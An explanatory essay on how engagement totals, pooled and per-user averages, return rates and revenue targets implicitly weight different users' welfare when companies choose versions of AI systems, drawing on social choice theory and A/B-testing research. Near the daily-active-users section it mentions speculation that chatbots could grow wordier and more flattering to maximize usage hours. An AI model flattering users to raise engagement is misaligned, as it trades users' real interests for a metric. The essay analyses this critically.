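# How engagement, revenue and pooled-rating metrics weigh different people's welfare in deployed AI

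## Adding up the welfare of different people

Companies use engagement, revenue and rating metrics to decide which version of an AI system to keep. A chatbot, or the software that orders a social media feed, serves millions of people who want different things, and the company can't ask each of them about every change. Instead it measures something it can count, such as hours of use, return visits, revenue or scores from people who grade answers, and keeps the changes that raise the number. Most changes suit some users better than others, so a company that follows the number is deciding whose gains outweigh whose losses, usually without stating a rule. Economists and philosophers were arguing about how to weigh one person's gains against another's losses, and whether this can be done scientifically, long before chatbots existed.

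Metrics shape AI systems mainly through two procedures. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares a metric between the groups. Because assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the version. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used earlier, during an assistant's training. Raters, who may be paid workers or volunteers, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use those picks to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, observe that most research on matching language models to human preferences takes this form, with one reward score for everybody.

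### What a utility number means

Welfare is how well a person's life or experience goes for them. Economists often represent it with a number called utility, which can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal utility only ranks options. If Ann prefers an excellent assistant to a decent one and a decent one to a poor one, the numbers 10, 6 and 0 describe her preferences as well as 100, 36 and 0 do. Cardinal utility also measures how large the differences between options are, and economists usually infer it from choices under risk. If Ann can choose between the decent assistant for certain and a coin flip between the excellent one and the poor one, the first set of numbers gives the flip an average utility of 5, less than 6, so she would choose the decent assistant. The second set gives it an average of 50, more than 36, so she would choose the flip. Her actual choice rules out one of the two sets.

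Her choices are equally consistent with doubling all three numbers, though. With 20, 12 and 0, the excellent assistant is still the best and the flip is worth 10, less than the middle option's 12, so she chooses as before. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give the general version in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. When a person's choices among gambles satisfy the consistency axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, there is a utility function whose average predicts those choices. Multiplying that function by a positive number or adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives another function that predicts the same choices.

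When two people's utilities are added together, the option with the higher total can depend on the scale used for each person. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 under version X of an assistant and 4 under version Y, while Ben's is 9 under X and 5 under Y. The totals are 10 for X and 9 for Y. Doubling Ann's numbers changes nothing she would ever do, but it makes the totals 11 for X and 13 for Y, which puts Y ahead.

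### Robbins and Arrow

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) made a famous objection to a popular argument for redistribution. The argument held that an extra pound means less to a person the more pounds he has, so moving pounds from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that returns diminish within one person's scale of preferences, but he rejected the step from there to a comparison between two people. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another can ask A, or watch what A does at current prices. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because each may claim the greater satisfaction, and a blood test would measure their blood rather than their satisfaction. Robbins concluded that the comparison is "essentially normative", a value judgment with no place in pure science.

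Robbins wrote that Western democracies assume, for purposes of taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He was content with that assumption as a convenience and believed that societies built on any other were unstable. But he saw no observation that could refute someone who insisted that members of their own caste felt ten times as much satisfaction as others. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment that Palgrave Macmillan reprinted in 1997, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

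Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory in 1951, left out comparisons between people and used only each person's ranking of the options. He wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers x to y, the group should too. The group's ranking of x against y should depend only on how people rank those two options. No single person should always get their way. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce an inconsistent group ranking. If one voter ranks x, y, z, another y, z, x, and a third z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so every option loses to another.

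### Which comparisons permit which rules

Amartya Sen reintroduced comparisons between people's welfare. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), he reported that cardinal utility alone does not avoid Arrow's theorem. This is because of the same doubling problem. If we can rescale Ann's utility without changing Ben's, we can't say whether her gain of 3 is larger or smaller than his loss of 4. Allowing some comparison between people does provide a way out, and even an ordinal one, such as "Ann is worse off than Ben", is enough.

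Which rule one can use depends on which comparisons of welfare one is prepared to make, because a rule is usable only if its result does not depend on any part of the numbers one regards as meaningless. With the original numbers for Ann and Ben, the totals are 10 under X and 9 under Y, so the sum rule picks X. The maximin rule picks the option under which the worst-off person is best off, which is Y, because that person is at 1 under X and at 4 under Y. Replacing all four numbers with their square roots preserves their order, so maximin still picks Y, but the totals become 4 and about 4.2, so the sum rule switches to Y. Adding 10 to Ann's original numbers alone keeps X's total ahead by 1, so the sum rule still picks X, but maximin switches to X because Ben is now the worst-off person under both options. The table follows the classification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social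 Choice Theory* and in *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers by Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

| What one can compare between people | Changes to the numbers that must not matter | Rules available |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each person only ranks options | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Nothing; each person has a cardinal scale | A separate multiple and constant for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions; a product of gains if everyone has a fixed fallback outcome |
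| Levels: who is worse off | One order-preserving change, the same for all | Maximin, among others |
| Gains and losses | The same multiple for all, separate constants | A sum, with or without unequal weights |
| Levels, gains and losses | The same multiple and constant for all | An average adjusted for inequality, among others |

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution picks the option that maximizes the product of people's gains in utility over a fallback. It doesn't require a common scale for utility, because doubling one person's utility doubles the product for every option and so doesn't change their ranking.

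Hall and colleagues apply the scheme to a grid operator who must order some solar producers to cut their output. If losing a kilowatt harms every producer equally on a common scale, the operator should minimize the total cut. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, the operator should keep the largest single cut as small as possible. If each producer's losses have their own unknown scale, the operator should maximize the product of the outputs the grid accepts. These policies impose different cuts on the same producers, and the operator cannot choose among them by studying the grid. Hall and colleagues remark that engineers mostly take such objectives from industry norms and conventions.

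All but the first two rows of the table require comparisons of the kind Robbins said nobody could test. Sen replied that such comparisons can be rough. Few people would doubt that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, and they can accept this without knowing exactly how one person's gains compare with another's losses. Sen also argued, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, that people can hardly understand each other's feelings without comparing them to their own. He also denied that the comparison has to concern feelings. One can instead compare incomes, or what people are able to do and be. There may be good reason to do so, since comparing feelings can hide the deprivation of a destitute person who has learned to take pleasure in very little.

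Choosing what to compare is also a value judgment, so Robbins is still right on that point. But Sen showed that consistent rules exist once someone has made that judgment, and that even limited comparisons are often enough to reach a decision.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi arrived at a sum by a different road in 1955. Suppose every individual, and also an observer who judges for the group, chooses among gambles in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern described. Suppose too that whenever all the individuals are indifferent between two gambles, the observer is indifferent as well. Then, in the formula Mongin (1994) gives, the observer's utility is

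*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that the observer's expected utility for a gamble can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities for it. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each individual's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the observer's. The same kind of averaging holds for a coin with any bias, so the observer's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities plus a constant. The individuals' choices do not determine the weights *a*, which also depend on the arbitrary scale chosen for each person's utility. Hall and colleagues note that comparisons between people enter Harsanyi's argument at this point.

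Harsanyi thought his theorem gave a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen thought the theorem was only about notation, because its utilities are whatever numbers predict choices among gambles. He saw no reason why those numbers should measure how well anyone's life goes. For instance, Ann may turn down a coin flip because she dislikes risk, even if the sure option isn't especially good for her.

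Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a partial reply to Sen. They start with a utilitarian who already has comparable welfare numbers and ranks riskless options by their sum. They show that if this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, the welfare numbers must also be the ones that predict choices under risk. Any other observer who accepts the conditions must then rank options by a weighted sum of the same numbers, though the weights need not be equal. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the ranking can be extended this way, and they acknowledge that it answers Sen without establishing utilitarianism.

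### Welfare weights, stated and implicit

A welfare weight is how much one unit of a given person's welfare adds to the total that somebody is maximizing. Hall and colleagues list reasons a designer might give for unequal weights: entitlements, priority levels, or the number of people each party represents. Equal weights need a reason as well. Rosenfeld and Xu use prediction accuracy as their example. An engineer who maximizes the share of correct predictions over all users is, in effect, maximizing a welfare sum in which every user gains the same amount from a correct prediction and has a weight of one. This choice may be sensible, but it depends on a judgment about how benefits should be distributed.

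Many objectives weight people in ways that are harder to see. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) derives these weights from how much a statistic changes when one person's outcome improves slightly. Average income rises by the same amount whoever receives an extra penny, so it weights everyone equally. The average of the square roots of income rises about ten times as much when the penny goes to someone with £1 as when it goes to someone with £100, so it gives the poorer person about ten times the weight.

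Kasy and Abebe then start with the decisions and ask which weights would make them the best ones, reversing the usual order of choosing weights first. In their model, a decision-maker can give each person some treatment (a job, a loan, a place in a programme) at a fixed cost. Treating someone is worthwhile when the person's weight times the person's gain exceeds the cost. So if the decisions are optimal, everyone who received the treatment must have a weight above cost divided by gain, and everyone who did not must have a weight below it. Suppose the cost is 10, and the decision-maker treats Carla, who gains 5, but not Dev, who would have gained 20. Carla's weight must then be above 2 and Dev's below 0.5. Whatever the decision-maker intended, these choices are optimal only if a unit of benefit to Carla counts more than four times as much as a unit to Dev.

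Weights that nobody stated but that would justify a decision somebody made are called implicit welfare weights. Kasy and Abebe treat them as one measure of people's "effective social power", because they want to know who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. Inferring these weights usually yields bounds rather than exact values, and it requires an estimate of what each person gains. A/B tests are a good source of such estimates because they assign treatments at random. The method does not reveal motives, because a decision-maker who misjudged Dev's gain would produce the same implicit weights as one who cared little about Dev.

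### From weights to metrics

The weight that a metric gives to a person is the change in the metric per unit of change in that person's welfare. For small changes, a company that always picks the version of its AI with the highest metric acts roughly as if it were maximizing the sum of people's welfare with those weights. This approximation fails when the metric changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as when a notification brings people back to an app without helping or harming them.

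Influence is a different quantity: how far *M* moves when the person's behaviour changes. A company can read influence off its usage logs without knowing anything about welfare. The two are connected, because a metric registers welfare only through what people do:

weight = influence × change in behaviour per unit of welfare.

Suppose *M* is total hours of use, so an extra hour from Ann counts the same as an extra hour from Ben. Now suppose an improvement makes each of them better off by one unit. Ann, who writes fiction with the assistant, enjoys it more and uses it for three more hours each week. Ben, who asks it about his taxes, gets his answer sooner and uses it for half an hour less. The weight on Ann's welfare is therefore 3 and the weight on Ben's is −0.5, and a company that maximized hours would have a reason to undo Ben's improvement.

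These metrics give zero weight to people whose behaviour does not respond, however much is at stake for them. Sen raised a similar objection to judging social welfare by votes, because a person who stays at home has no direct say in the result, and the votes cast cannot show how one person's gain compares with another's loss.

### One hundred users

The following invented example compares metrics on the same people. An assistant has 100 users in three groups, and the company can ship only one of three versions, A, B or C.

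| Group | Users | Use per person | Payment | Best version for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 30 hours a week | Nothing | A |
| Top subscribers | 5 | 1 hour a week | $200 a month each | B |
| Everyone else | 85 | 1 hour a week | $20 a month from 20 of them, nothing from the other 65 | C |

If the company counts heads, C wins with 85% of users, against 10% for A and 5% for B. A headcount treats every user alike but leaves out how much each gains or loses. Suppose the five top subscribers do equally well under A and C. Moving from A to C then helps 85 people and hurts the 10 heavy users, and total welfare falls if each heavy user loses more than 8.5 times what each of the 85 gains. The headcount is the same whether or not that happens, so the company would have to compare gains and losses between people to find out whether total welfare falls.

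## What usage totals, averages and return rates count

To count how many of its 100 users each version served best, the company in the example had to know which version was best for each person. But its logs record only how long people stayed, what they clicked and whether they came back. Four common metrics each turn such logs into a single number. In the formulas below, person *i* spends *h*ᵢ hours with the product and produces *n*ᵢ events, such as messages or page views. The average score of those events is *r*ᵢ, which might be satisfaction per message or the share of page views that led to a click. There are *N* people, and Σ means a sum over all of them.

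| Metric | Formula | Influence of person *i* |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | Σ*h*ᵢ | 1 for each extra hour |
| Pooled average | Σ*n*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ | *n*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ for each point added to *r*ᵢ |
| Per-user average | Σ*r*ᵢ / *N* | 1 / *N* for each point added to *r*ᵢ |
| Daily active users | Σ*a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is 1 if the person comes that day and 0 if not | 1 if a change brings the person in, 0 if they would have come anyway |

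### Total time

Every extra hour counts the same, but if everyone responds to an improvement by the same percentage, heavy users add more hours. Suppose each version of the assistant raises use by 10% among the people it suits best and leaves everyone else's use unchanged. Version A suits the 10 heavy users, who supply 300 of the 390 weekly hours, so it adds 30 hours a week. Version C adds 8.5 hours and version B adds half an hour. The company ships A, which best suits the 10% of users who account for 77% of the hours.

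This result depends on the percentages being equal. A new version moves the metric only by changing how much people use the assistant, and someone who already spends 30 hours a week with it may have little time to add. If A raised the heavy users' time by only 1%, it would add 3 hours, and the company would ship C.

In real products, the larger response sometimes comes from heavy users and sometimes from light ones. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a change to the feed of the shopping app Taobao that drew on items the system had scored highly for a user but never shown. A measure of how much users discovered rose by 8.91 percentage points among the most active users and fell by 0.03 among the least active. Active users generate more ranking traffic, so the system had more unseen items to offer them. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020)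 found that notifications and faster pages mostly brought in LinkedIn's least engaged members. Its analysis of thousands of A/B tests also showed that changes with no effect on the average often helped some members and hurt others.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues also proposed a total with different weights. They multiply the ordinary total by 1 − *A*, where *A* is the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality. A parameter ε sets how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. Differentiating the adjusted total shows that an extra hour from person *i* counts in proportion to *h*ᵢ^(−ε). At ε = 0, the adjusted total equals the ordinary one. At ε = 0.5, an extra hour from someone who already spends 30 hours counts about 0.18 times as much as an extra hour from someone who spends one. If everyone again responds by the same percentage, the heavy users' share of the influence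 falls from 77% to 38%, and C wins with 59%.

To find a decision-maker's ε, they ask the person to imagine a site heading for a million sessions a week, with half the users accounting for 95% of them, and to say how many sessions would be worth giving up to bring that share down to 70%. The answer makes an implicit weight explicit, but the weight is on sessions, not welfare. For example, when LinkedIn reduced inequality in engagement by bundling notifications to its most engaged members, the index would have fallen whether or not those members liked the change. More use also doesn't always mean more welfare. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts because they are angry and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

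### Pooled averages against per-user averages

A company that divides all clicks by all page views uses a pooled average. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) rewrites this kind of ratio as an average of each person's own rate, weighted by their number of events. If messages are proportional to hours in the 100-user example, each heavy user gets 7.7% of the weight in average satisfaction per message, and each of the others gets about 0.26%. A per-user average gives everyone 1%, but one message from a heavy user then counts one-thirtieth as much as one from anybody else. A company therefore can't give every person equal weight and every message equal weight at once.

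The two averages can rank versions differently. Suppose version A raises satisfaction by 0.1 per message among the 10 heavy users and lowers it by 0.1 among the other 90. The pooled average rises by (300 − 90) × 0.1 / 390, or about 0.054, but the per-user average falls by (90 − 10) × 0.1 / 100, or 0.08.

Experimenters disagree about whether to use the pooled average or the per-user average. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (Nie, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) reports that many people find the pooled average more natural, and that papers from LinkedIn, Microsoft, Uber and Yandex use it. It matches what most people mean by a click rate. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) notes that the pooled average equals clicks per user divided by page views per user, so an analyst can check which of the two has changed. A textbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu generally recommends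 the per-user average because it is less sensitive to outliers, such as bots that view thousands of pages. Nie and colleagues call the per-user average "a fairness metric" because it treats each user equally. They consider both averages useful, and say that practitioners slightly prefer the pooled one for search experiments and the per-user one for advertising.

In real tests at eBay, where Nie worked, the per-user and pooled averages have moved in opposite directions. The team's worked example has one user from each of two segments in each group. If the events are page views, the control group's first user clicks on 200 of 300 and the second on 10 of 30. In the treatment group, the first clicks on 20 of 24 and the second on 100 of 200. The click rate is higher under treatment in both segments, at 83% against 67% and 50% against 33%, so the per-user average rises by 0.17. Yet the pooled average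 falls by 0.10, because the segment with the higher click rate supplied 91% of the page views in the control group but only 11% in the treatment group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An analyst who looked at each segment separately would see that this treatment raised the rate in both, whereas version A pleased one group at another's expense.

Averages can also rise because dissatisfied people leave. Adding one event from person *i* at that person's usual score changes a pooled average *R* by roughly (*r*ᵢ − *R*) / Σ*n*ᵢ. This is negative for anyone who scores below *R*, so a company can raise its average satisfaction by driving such people away. The same is true of a per-user average if they leave altogether. Even a harmless change in the denominator makes a ratio hard to interpret. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports that personalized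 news recommendations raised click rates by over 9%, 12% and 21% among readers of low, medium and high activity. But the most active readers also saw over 18% fewer items each. Multiplying the two changes suggests that their clicks per person hardly moved, so the higher click rate doesn't mean that they read 21% more. They may have found what they wanted sooner, which is how the study interprets the result.

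Nie and colleagues looked for a statistical way to choose between the averages. If a person's events are unrelated to one another, 30 of them carry 30 times as much information as one. If they are always identical, they carry no more than one does. Between these extremes, when a person's events have correlation ρ, the least noisy average gives each person a weight proportional to

*n*ᵢ / (1 + (*n*ᵢ − 1)ρ).

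In eBay's data ρ was about 0.10 for one metric and 0.56 for another. By this formula, someone with 30 events should count about 8 times as much as someone with one event on the first metric, and 1.7 times as much on the second. (The team's own estimator replaces the weight with *n*ᵢ^(1−ρ), which is close only for people with few events. At 30 events it gives about 22 and 4.5.)

This solution assumes that everyone in a segment has the same underlying rate, so that both averages estimate the same number and the weights affect only the noise. The data for the second metric don't fit that assumption well. The per-user average was about 0.033 higher than the pooled one, about 25 times the standard error of either, so frequent and infrequent users probably behave differently. In that case the two averages measure different things, and the company can't decide whose behaviour to measure by making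 its estimates more precise.

Some evidence suggests that counting by person is better for business. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) draws on 153 tests from the short-video apps ShareChat and Moj. Raw counts of likes or plays could move significantly in the opposite direction from the company's main long-term goal, which the study attributes to the few "power users" who generate most events. Counts calculated for each person first, such as the number of days on which someone played at least a certain number of videos, tracked the goal more reliably. Because the study judged both kinds of count against the company's goal, it doesn't show which better tracks users' welfare.

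The same ambiguity appears in research that aims to maximize welfare. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) defines user welfare as "the overall volume and quality of interactions between users and content". That wording gives more weight to people who interact more. But the paper's formula averages over a distribution of users, so it counts everyone equally unless frequent visitors appear in the distribution more than once.

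### Daily active users and return rates

A person who sends one message and a person who stays for six hours both add one to that day's count of active users. This limits how much each person can add. If the heavy users in the example come every day whichever version they get, version A can't raise the count, however much better it makes their week, and these users can only lower the count by leaving.

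Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that person *i* comes on a given day, so the expected count is Σ*p*ᵢ. Economists often model yes-or-no decisions with an S-shaped logistic curve, on which a small increase in the product's value to person *i* raises *p*ᵢ in proportion to *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is 0.25 for a person who comes half the time and 0.0099, about 25 times less, for one who comes either 99% or 1% of the time. Other curves would give other ratios, but nobody can go above 100%, so the metric always gives more weight to marginal users, who are close to undecided about coming. For the same reason, a company can make its product a little worse for its most devoted users with little effect on the count.

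Retention and churn metrics have the same structure. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses next-day retention, the percentage of one day's active users who are active again the next day. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit that compared recommendations meant to retain users against ones meant to produce the most matches. It counted a previously active user as lost only if they were never active during the test. A good match for someone who was certain to log in again would not change the number of users counted as lost.

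Engineers who want to raise return rates therefore look for people whose habits might change. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) takes users who were active on at most one day in each of two weeks and looks for behaviour that precedes a jump to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. Only about 4% of these users make the jump, and what they do with the content predicts the jump better than how much content they see. Gains in retention are usually small. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* reports increases of 0.67% and 0.36% in seven-day retention from two online tests, and cites earlier work with gains of around 0.06%.

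Counting people instead of actions can also change the apparent size of an effect. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest test with about 12 million users in each group. On one measure of same-day revisits, actions per user rose by 0.65%, while the number of users who revisited rose by 0.93%.

The marginal user can be a heavy user. The blog post *eternalizing septembers* presents an economic model in which people first decide whether to join a platform and then how many hours to spend there. The platform can make its design more generic, which makes membership less valuable to its original "hobbyists" but keeps other people online for longer. If its income depends on hours, it will accept losing several hobbyists to gain one newcomer who stays all evening. A count of daily users, by contrast, gives that newcomer the same weight as someone who visits briefly. The model's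 result depends on the post's explicit assumption that the people who most value the platform for what it is also get the least out of each extra hour. The post also speculates that chatbots could become wordier and more flattering in the same way.

### Who appears in a short test

Even a per-user average covers only the people who use the product during the test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 100 users who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so heavy users make up about two-thirds of the sample but only half of the population.

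If a person visits on any given day with probability *p*, and the visits are independent, the chance of appearing at least once in *k* days is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

After a week, the test would include over 99% of the website's light users. But a very light user, who visits one day in twenty, has only about a 51% chance of appearing in a two-week test, a typical length according to *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

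Wang and colleagues calculate the resulting error in a common metric, the average daily outcome per user, which counts a zero for each day a user is absent. The test overstates the effect because it divides the total effect by the number of people who appeared instead of by everyone. On the one-day test above, the estimate is a third too high. For longer tests, the error is approximately a constant divided by the test's length, *k*, so doubling the length reduces the error by only about half. The constant is larger when the product has many very light users.

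Their correction uses this pattern. If a test of *k* days gives an estimate *h*(*k*) = *a* + *b*/*k*, where *a* is the true effect, then

*k* × *h*(*k*) − (*k* − 1) × *h*(*k* − 1) = *a*,

because the two *b* terms cancel. To get a stable value for *h*(*k* − 1), they leave out each day in turn and average the results, a method statisticians call the jackknife. In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the correction reduced the average error from 0.022 to −0.002. When they added a novelty effect that faded as people got used to the change, it reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013. They also report that on several real data sets the corrected estimates were closer to the results of long tests.

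The method assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people visit, so it can't be used for many changes meant to bring people back. It also doesn't change the metric's weights. The true effect it is meant to estimate is the average of *p* times the effect per active day, so a daily visitor still counts 20 times as much as someone who visits one day in twenty. Microsoft's experimenters also use a "double average", which Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues define as each user's average per active day, averaged across users. This removes the factor *p*. It has no heavy-user bias when a change affects everyone equally, but if heavy and light users respond differently, the missing light users still distort it.

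### Training on logged behaviour

Engineers also train models on usage logs, and people who do more leave more examples. A common way to train a recommender is to teach it to score each item a user has interacted with above items the user hasn't touched. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) draw training examples from each user in proportion to *d*^α, where *d* is the user's number of interactions and α is a number that sets the weighting. At α = 1 every interaction counts equally, and at α = 0 every user counts equally. If interactions were proportional to hours in the 100-user example, the heavy users would supply 77% of the training examples at α = 1, 38% at α = 0.5 and 10% at α = 0. In the three public data sets they studied, which cover location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews,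 the more active half of users made about 75% to 80% of the interactions.

Activity can also have an effect inside the model. Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists a little with every example. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) explains that if two people have similar tastes, the more active one ends up with larger numbers, which then cause larger changes to the lists of the items that person interacts with. The paper proposes scaling every user's list to the same overall magnitude during training.

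Equal weights are not always better for everyone, though. Liu and colleagues trained a model on a random set of users, then added data from one other type of user at a time and measured how well the model predicted the original set's choices. Adding very active users with unusual tastes improved overall predictions most in all three data sets, perhaps partly because the comparison added equal numbers of users and active users bring more data each. Still, a light user can benefit from a system that learns mainly from heavy users, so people don't necessarily benefit in proportion to the data they contribute.

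When a chatbot is trained on thumbs-up clicks, a signal OpenAI has used, each person's share of the training data depends on how many answers they read and how often they click, so people who never click supply none. If everyone in the example clicked on 1% of answers, the heavy users would supply 77% of the clicks. If the other 90 users clicked on 10% of answers instead, the heavy users would supply only 25%.

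### Accounts are not people

In all of these formulas, a user is whatever the company logs as one. Nie and colleagues use "user" for any unit that a test assigns at random, which may be a browser identifier. Someone who visits on a phone and a laptop without signing in can then count as two users, while a family that shares an account counts as one. Suppose each of the 10 heavy users in the example splits their time between three browsers, and everyone else uses one. The company would see 120 users, and the heavy users' share of a per-user average would rise from 10% to 25%. Total time would not change, because it is the sum of hours across all accounts.

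## What revenue and profit targets count

Hours, clicks and visits show that people used a product, but not how much it was worth to them. Revenue seems to come closer to measuring that. Economists often measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to have it, and someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant presumably values it at $20 a month or more. A revenue target therefore gives more weight to people who gain more from the product, but also to people who have more money.

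### What a dollar measures

Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics. A 1% raise then adds the same amount of welfare at every income. Now imagine that an improved assistant makes two users better off by 0.001 units of welfare each. One earns *y* = $100,000 a year and the other *y* = $10,000. The most either would pay is the amount *x* that cancels out the gain:

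ln(*y* − *x*) + 0.001 = ln(*y*), so *x* ≈ 0.001*y*.

The richer user would pay about $100 and the poorer one about $10. Their gains are equal by assumption, but a company that adds up willingness to pay counts the richer user's gain ten times as much.

The factor of ten comes from the logarithm. More generally, economists assume that the welfare from an extra dollar is proportional to *y*^(−η), where *y* is income and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A user with ten times the income would then pay 10^η times as much for the same gain. The logarithm corresponds to η = 1. At η = 1.3, the figure in British government guidance, the richer user would pay about 20 times as much. Adding up willingness to pay also adds up welfare only at η = 0, where a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

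This assumes that both users turn money into welfare in the same way, which Robbins thought nobody could test. If the richer user got ten times as much welfare out of everything, an extra dollar would add the same amount to both users' welfare, but neither would change what they buy.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit that could put people's utilities on one scale. Money would work if an extra dollar added the same amount to a person's utility however much they already had. When it doesn't, economists sometimes use "money metric" utility, the amount of money a person would need at fixed prices to be as well off as they are. Caradonna and Raines see limited justification for comparing these amounts between people, and quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who called adding them up a "perversion". They also construct a case where two tax reforms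 raise the same revenue, but adding up money metrics ranks them in the opposite order from adding up utilities that share a unit. A group of people may have several possible shared units, however, and choosing among them can require a value judgment.

### Negishi's weights

Markets weight people by their money even though nobody in them adds up anyone's welfare. Takashi Negishi proved a version of this in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960). In a competitive market, where no buyer or seller can influence prices, the outcome is the one that maximizes

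*α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ, with *α*ᵢ = 1/*λ*ᵢ.

Here *U*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility and *λ*ᵢ is their marginal utility of income, the utility they get from one more dollar. Each person keeps buying a good until the last unit adds only *λ*ᵢ times its price to their utility. Multiplying by the weight 1/*λ*ᵢ leaves the price, which is the same for everybody, so moving a unit from one buyer to another can't raise the weighted sum. With logarithmic utility, *λ*ᵢ is 1/*y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is the person's income, so their weight equals their income.

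These weights also cancel out the choice of scale. In the earlier example, doubling Ann's utility numbers changed which version of the assistant had the higher total. Under Negishi's formula, doubling her numbers also doubles her *λ* and halves her weight, so the weighted total stays the same. A market therefore works without a common scale for welfare, and for the same reason we can't infer one from market outcomes.

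Negishi used the weights to prove that a competitive equilibrium exists, not to recommend them. He starts with any set of weights, finds the allocation with the highest weighted sum of utilities, and works out the prices that go with it. He then lowers the weight of anyone who can't afford their share at those prices and raises the weight of anyone with money left over. At an equilibrium, the weights need no further adjustment, and people who owned more to begin with have larger weights.

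He also assumed that producing more of something never makes it cheaper per unit. This doesn't fit AI well, because a company spends heavily on training a model before the model answers any questions. AI companies can also set their own prices. The theorem describes what an ideal market would maximize, and a real company's revenue can differ from that in several ways.

Climate economists have already argued about whether to use Negishi's weights as a target. Many of their models use these weights to calculate the best carbon price, partly because equal weights would make the models recommend large transfers from rich countries to poor ones. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, Negishi's weights work like "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights work approximately like "one person, one vote". In Lang's simulations, switching to equal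 weights raises the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. Most of the increase comes from Africa, which is the poorest region and suffers the most from warming.

Modellers who use Negishi's weights can say that they are simulating markets, not judging them. Lang accepts this distinction but points out that anyone who uses such a model to recommend a policy needs a separate ethical argument for the weights. Similarly, a revenue forecast can predict very well what users will pay for, but the company still needs a separate ethical argument to decide whose preferred version of a product it ought to ship.

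### Revenue from the hundred users

In the example of 100 users, five people pay $200 a month and 20 pay $20, so the first five supply $1,000 of the $1,400 in monthly revenue. Suppose each version would raise payments by 10% among the people it suits best. Version B would bring in another $100 a month, C another $40 and A nothing. The company ships B, which best suits the 5% of users who supply 71% of its revenue. The 75 users who pay nothing, including the ten heavy users, have no influence on the choice.

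The payments are only a rough guide even to willingness to pay. A subscriber who pays $20 might have paid $25 or $500. Someone who pays nothing may still value the assistant highly, since the company never asked them for money. If an employer pays the $200, the amount depends more on the employer's budget than on the user's.

### The marginal buyer

Paying more doesn't always give a person more influence over what a company builds. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence considered a monopoly that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. When everyone pays one price, that price can rise only as far as the marginal buyer, the one closest to leaving, will accept. If *n* people buy, a small improvement in quality raises revenue by

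*n* × (what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer),

while its total worth to buyers is

*n* × (what it is worth to the average buyer).

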